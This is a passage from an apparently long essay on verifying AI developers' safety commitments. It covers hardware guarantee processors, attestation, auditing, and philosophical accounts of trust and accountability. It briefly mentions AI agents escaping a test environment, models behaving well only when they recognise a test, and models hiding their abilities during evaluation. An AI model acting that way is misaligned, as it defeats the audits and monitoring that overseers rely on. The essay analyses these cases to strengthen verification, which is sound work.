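Most of these checks can only reveal a broken promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses hardware that could also prevent one. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip and control what the chip may do. An enclosure around both would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

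Suppose a company promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations before 1 January 2028 unless an auditor approves. The guarantee processors could store this rule, add up the operations across connected chips and stop the job at the limit. They would accept a change to the rule only if both the company and the auditor had signed it. The rule would lapse on 1 January 2028, like the time lock on Schelling's bank vault, except that the company and the auditor could together lift it early. The processors would also need a clock that the company couldn't set forward.

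An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. If a useless rule would cost the company $100 million over five years, letting it lapse after the first year would reduce the cost to about $20 million. The company could renew a rule that had worked well.

Each chip could instead require a licence that expires, perhaps every 30 days, and stop working if the issuer refused to renew it. This would give the issuer a great deal of power. Aarne and Petrie warn that one group of countries could exploit deliberate flaws in such a mechanism to restrict another's chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

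Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A secret training run would need many sabotaged devices, but stealing a finished model might take only one, which the tests would almost certainly miss.

No such system was in general use when these papers appeared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips.

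### Computers outside the scheme

A developer could serve the audited model from attested servers and still run a different one internally, like the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The proofs customers receive would be valid but wouldn't reveal the second model.

Closing this gap requires finding the other computers. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A company could also evade any scheme that depends on new hardware by stockpiling older chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of these older chips. They accept that it would miss small numbers of chips, which would be more useful for running a stolen model than for training a frontier one.

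### The right model can still be unsafe

Even if every check succeeds, the customer knows only that the audited model produced her answer and that it got a certain score on certain tests. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the model produced toxic text in 2.4% of test cases, but the TEE would also have signed a score of 24%. If the test was poor, the score is meaningless even though the proof is valid. Matching hashes also can't reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because its hash is the same during the test and afterwards.

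An attestation should also cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud that publishes a policy specifying both the approved model and the approved instructions. A policy for agents would also have to specify their tools and network access. OpenAI's agents escaped through a weakness in their test environment, and a proof of which model was running would have remained valid throughout the break-in.

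Any update to the weights, however small, changes the hash. A developer that improves its model every week therefore has to arrange weekly audits or let customers' software warn of a mismatch. The warning is a nuisance for the developer, but customers learn from it that the audit no longer covers the model they are using.

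## How much trust is left after everything checkable has been checked?

A customer whose software confirms that she is using the audited model still depends on whoever wrote that software, made the chip and designed the audit. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, by the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), gives a reason to doubt the boldest case for verification, which is that better checks will eventually remove such dependence, so that nobody needs to trust an AI developer at all. O'Neill writes that people who have a guarantee or a proof don't need trust, but she thinks all guarantees are incomplete. When auditors check the accounts, for example, somebody still has to trust the auditors.

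Game theorists have described a setting in which verification can fully replace trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish strangers end up with 1 point each. Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then makes the choice. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", they get 3 points each. A player who switched to a program that defects would get only 1, because the two programs would no longer match. The players can therefore cooperate without knowing anything about each other's character.

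Outsiders can't read a company the way they can read a program, and its board can reverse a decision within days. Even the two players need some assurance that the code they read is the code that will run.

### The locked safe

Suppose a child asks for a new video game and promises not to play it during exam week. The parents agree, on condition that the game and the console stay in a time-locked safe that week. They check the door, the timer and the lock. They then have to trust the safe instead of the child's willpower. They also have to assume that the child won't play at a friend's house or buy a second copy.

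One account of verified promises divides this arrangement into a kernel and a context. The kernel is the mechanism that checks or enforces the promise, in this case the safe. The context is whatever else must be true for the mechanism's result to show that the child kept the promise, in this case the assumption about friends and second copies. People can inspect and test a kernel, but they usually have to judge the context from common sense and from what they know of the people and institutions involved, so they are rarely as sure of it.

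If the parents are 99% sure that the safe will hold and 80% sure that the child has no other way to play, they should be about 79% sure that the child can't play (assuming the two are independent). Being 99.9% sure of a better safe would raise this only to 80%. Calling the friend's parents might make them 95% sure that the child has no other way to play, which would raise their overall confidence to 94%. Much of the technical work on AI verification goes into strengthening safeguards, like building a better safe, but in many cases it would now do more good to check for ways around them.

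Cryptocurrencies, whose designers hoped to replace trust in bankers with trust in code, have failed both through bugs and through mistaken assumptions about how people would behave. In 2016, attackers used a bug to drain about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program. A mathematical check of the code might have prevented this. In 2022, the digital currency UST, which was supposed to stay worth one dollar, collapsed together with its sister token, LUNA. The crash wiped out about $45 billion of market value in under a week, although the code worked as written. UST's holders had assumed that traders would keep wanting LUNA, and no inspection of the code could have confirmed that.

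Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs. Even very good kernels, the parts of these programs that do the checking, have flaws. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in one proof assistant, Rocq, and found seven ways to make it accept a proof of a false theorem. Rocq's developers fixed the bugs. Users of another proof assistant, Lean, can run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, so a mistake in one checker is less likely to go unnoticed.

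Shifting trust is still worthwhile if it moves to something more trustworthy. People who transfer money online rely on encryption to confirm they are dealing with their own bank, and on regulators and deposit insurance in case the bank is badly run, so few of them need to know whether the bankers are good people. Attestation is beginning to give AI customers an equivalent of the encryption, but they have nothing much like the deposit insurance.

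### One commitment, taken apart

A developer might promise not to release any model that gives useful help in making a biological weapon. The developer could give an outside auditor one of the two digital keys needed for a release, which the auditor would use only after testing the model.

| Part of the arrangement | What someone can check | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The two keys | Engineers can confirm that the servers refuse to run a model for customers without both | Nobody has copied the auditor's key or tampered with the servers since |
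| The tests | A second group can repeat them | The model didn't hide its abilities, and a weapon-maker would ask similar questions |
| The word "release" | The auditor can compare the models customers use with those she approved | No partner, employee or thief has a dangerous model that she didn't approve |
| The choice of danger | Anyone can read the promise | Biological weapons are among the dangers that most need a promise |

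The kernel includes the keys and the running of the tests, and engineers could make both very reliable. Most of the remaining trust concerns the context. For instance, the developer could give a dangerous model to a foreign partner under a contract that calls the transfer a "research collaboration", and both keys would still work. Outsiders can look for such weaknesses by asking, for each row, how the developer could technically keep the promise and still cause the harm.

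### Where the checks run out

Some things, such as motives, would stay uncertain under any system of verifiable commitments. An auditor can establish that a company paid for 200 hours of tests, but not whether its chief executive hoped the tests would find anything. Often the motive doesn't matter, and on Hawley's account of trust a company need only keep its commitments to be trustworthy. Motives start to matter when circumstances change, for instance if the legislature repeals a fine that the company feared.

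Rules also fail to cover every situation. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and nearly all contracts about complicated matters are. Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman argued that it then matters a great deal who has the right to decide in the situations the contract doesn't cover. Under voluntary AI safety commitments, the company nearly always has that right, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale.

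A developer can also do work outside the area that the auditor examines. Auditors can widen that area, and compute accounting can expose a large hidden training run. But an auditor who has examined everything she was shown or asked for still has to judge whether she should have asked for something else.

Finally, companies usually choose what to promise. If outsiders give credit only for verified promises, a developer has a reason to make promises that are easy to verify. It can prove that a model hasn't changed since the audit, so it may advertise that and say little about whether its AI research is moving faster than its staff can supervise. Similarly, O'Neill noticed that officials chose performance indicators for British hospitals and schools because they were easy to measure and control. A growing list of verified claims could therefore distract people from the dangers that are hardest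 to measure.

### Does character matter most in the gaps?

In one sense, the character of a company's leaders matters most where the checks run out. Where rules are inspected and enforced, a scrupulous chief executive and an unscrupulous one will act much the same, but in an emergency that no rule covers, a lot depends on which of them is in charge. Leaders also decide how much access to give auditors, at least until a law requires a set amount.

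Outsiders have the least evidence about a developer's character where they cannot check its conduct. O'Neill points out in the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false promise fails if everyone can see through it. Good conduct in small matters is some evidence of character, especially if it was voluntary and slightly embarrassing, like Anthropic's admission that it had finished a round of tests three days late. But someone building trust for one large deception would also behave well in small matters. Leaders can also leave, and the people formally in charge may lack the power to act, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

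Good character is therefore valuable where no rule applies, but outsiders shouldn't accept it as a reason to leave those gaps open. They could instead follow Hart and Grossman and ask for a different decision-maker. A commitment might require that, if something happens that no rule covers, the company stop work on the affected model for 72 hours while a committee from outside management decides what to do. The committee members' character would then matter, but none of them would have a bonus that depended on the decision.

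### O'Neill's case against too much accountability

O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. She thinks the common aim of increasing trust is mistaken, since Bernard Madoff's clients trusted him with billions of dollars and would have been better off trusting him less.

An audit can help by giving people indirect evidence about work they can't judge themselves. O'Neill asks whether any such system makes people behave in a more trustworthy way, and whether it helps others decide whom to trust. She thinks many systems fail at least one of these tests. Hospitals judged by their waiting lists have a reason to favour whichever procedures shorten the lists fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Doctors give patients consent forms that are too complicated to understand, so although the doctor may be trustworthy, the form doesn't help anyone see that.

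Both problems could easily arise in AI. A safety researcher who has to document every test has less time to look into a strange result. Anyone can read Anthropic's 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but few customers could judge whether the tests it describes were any good.

O'Neill's weakest argument is that accountability has failed by its own standard, because people in Britain reported less trust in institutions during the decades when governments were demanding more accountability. She says herself in the 2002 lectures that polls are a poor guide to whom people trust, since people who claim not to trust the police still call them when in trouble. Inspections also reveal failures, and if people then trust an institution less, their trust may be better placed than before.

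Some of O'Neill's contemporaries defended the inspectors. The presenter of BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), a former inspector, disagreed with her first lecture and praised the culture of accountability. At the British Academy's 2008 panel discussion *Trust in Public Life*, which included O'Neill, another speaker argued that moderate suspicion of power is healthy. This argument is stronger for AI companies than for the nurses and teachers O'Neill had in mind. Heavy-handed inspection can damage nurses' professional training, ethical codes and direct relationships with the people they serve. AI developers have much more power and no comparable professional tradition to damage.

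O'Neill would keep audits, but she asks for "more intelligent accountability". Supporters of stronger checks can accept both of her tests. An auditor could publish two plain-language pages explaining what she concluded, how sure she is and what she couldn't examine, and give the full report to a regulator. The auditor would have to write the short version herself, because O'Neill warns against giving audits to professionals and public relations to everyone else.

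### Power's auditable organisations

Michael Power, an accounting professor, called the spread of auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities the "audit explosion". According to the London School of Economics, where he works, Power found that organisations were introducing numerical performance measures to make themselves auditable, and that this was changing them in ways nobody had intended. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for managing it and whether that system leaves records, and the organisation then puts its effort into the records.

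A developer could document a response to every alert its monitoring raises and still make the wrong decision each time. If an auditor judged monitoring by the share of alerts with a documented staff response, OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 might well have counted as a success, since staff considered it and advised that the test could continue.

Power's account is more of a warning than an established law. In *The audit society*, an essay looking back on his earlier book, Power (2000) acknowledged that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that the explosion in auditing wasn't confined to Britain. The accounting scholar Josephine Maltby went further in *There is no such thing as audit society*. She granted that Power's phrases had become extraordinarily popular, but her title strongly suggests that she rejects his diagnosis.

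Supporters of checks can also reply that auditors should test the work as well as the records. In the Gujarat trial, engineers measured the smoke again instead of reading the factory's paperwork. With the agreement of one or two executives, an auditor of an AI company could have a harmless agent try to leave its test environment, then time how long the staff took to notice and stop it.

### The hidden costs of control

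Checks might also discourage people from doing more than they have to. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a two-player game. The agent received 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who started with nothing. Every point the agent gave was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. The agents said what they would give in each case.

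| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift if the principal imposed it | Average gift if the principal left the choice free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

A principal who required at least 5 points received about 24 on average, after doubling, compared with about 50 if she set no minimum. The 20-point minimum reduced her earnings much less, because the extra points it forced from the least generous agents nearly made up for what the others held back. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum, and most of those said they saw it as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it.

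Later evidence for the effect is weaker. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study and classes its outcome as mixed. In that replication, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to cancel the benefits of control. Laboratory studies in several countries have also found that the share of people who react badly to control varies.

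A company can't feel insulted, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it may apply to the people who work there. An engineer who used to report anything odd might start reporting only what the form requires, and engineers who do more than the rules require are especially valuable in situations the rules don't cover. But the agents in the game had no reason other than generosity to give anything, whereas developers also have customers and lawsuits to consider. A law that covers every large developer is also closer to a minimum set by the experimenters than to one set by the principal, since it doesn't single anyone out for distrust. The Gujarat trial is better evidence about companies, and the factories in it cut their pollution when the audits became stricter.

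The experiment is still a reason to avoid very low minimum standards. If careful developers already spend 200 hours on a test, a rule that requires ten may do little to improve careless developers' testing and may give careful developers an excuse to do less.

### When a pass counts for too much

O'Neill considers it obvious that audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having. An audit can do harm even if the company is fairly trustworthy and the auditor makes no mistakes, because people may act as if the auditor had found more than she did.

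Suppose a hypothetical hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that an AI agent will leak all the patient records it can open, so it lets the agent open only 1,000. The expected loss is 20 records. The agent then passes an audit, during which the developer fixes a few flaws, and the real chance of a leak falls to 1%. Because the agent has been audited, the hospital's managers assume the chance is now 0.1% and let it open 10,000 records. They think the expected loss is 10 records, but it is 100, five times what it was before the audit. Patients are worse off even though the agent is safer, because the managers overestimated the improvement and gave the agent too much access.

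Passing an audit of one claim can improve the reputation of the whole company. Schneier fears a similar effect, in which users' affection for a chatbot spreads to its maker. The developer has little reason to correct this. An auditor can do more by listing what she didn't examine on the first page of her report and forbidding the company to advertise the result without that list.

No wording will remove the danger completely, because customers rely on audits so that they can stop checking for themselves. It matters whether they relax only about the things the auditor examined or about everything. The hospital could reasonably have let the agent open 2,000 records after the audit, since the expected loss would still have been 20.

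### Decisions that aren't the company's to make

Some people would object to leaving certain decisions to AI developers even if everyone could verify everything the developers said. Suppose a company proves that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people, or ten deaths on average, and that the model will save far more lives than that by speeding up medical research. It still isn't obvious that the company is entitled to release it, because most of the people it would put at risk are not its customers and haven't been asked.

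Philip Pettit offers one explanation in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, better evidence of a developer's good behaviour doesn't answer the objection, because the developer still has the power to interfere.

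Medicine already separates the evidence about a drug from the decision about whether its risks are acceptable. A drug company runs the trials, officials check the data, and a public agency decides whether the benefits justify the risks. The company may know more about the drug than anyone at the agency, but that doesn't give it the right to decide how much risk patients should face.

Defenders of the developers can point out that companies, including lorry makers, often impose risks on strangers without a public vote. But governments set safety standards for lorries, and a badly designed lorry is unlikely to kill thousands of people in one accident. A more serious worry is that governments may be slow or poorly informed, or may want powerful AI for themselves. An official who could block a release could also use that power to reward friendly companies. These are good reasons to divide the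 power between legislatures, courts and independent agencies, but weaker reasons to leave it with the developer, because voters can at least remove a government, while even most of Anthropic's stockholders can't remove its board.

The objection applies to only some of a developer's decisions. Prices, features and a chatbot's tone of voice can stay private decisions. The case for a public decision is strongest when the harm could be severe or irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A company's choice to let AI systems carry out its AI research with little human involvement is harder to classify, because it looks like an internal staffing matter but the results could affect everyone. If a public agency took over such decisions, it would need verification at least as much as customers do now, because it would have to know whether the developer's figures were right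 and whether the developer had obeyed.
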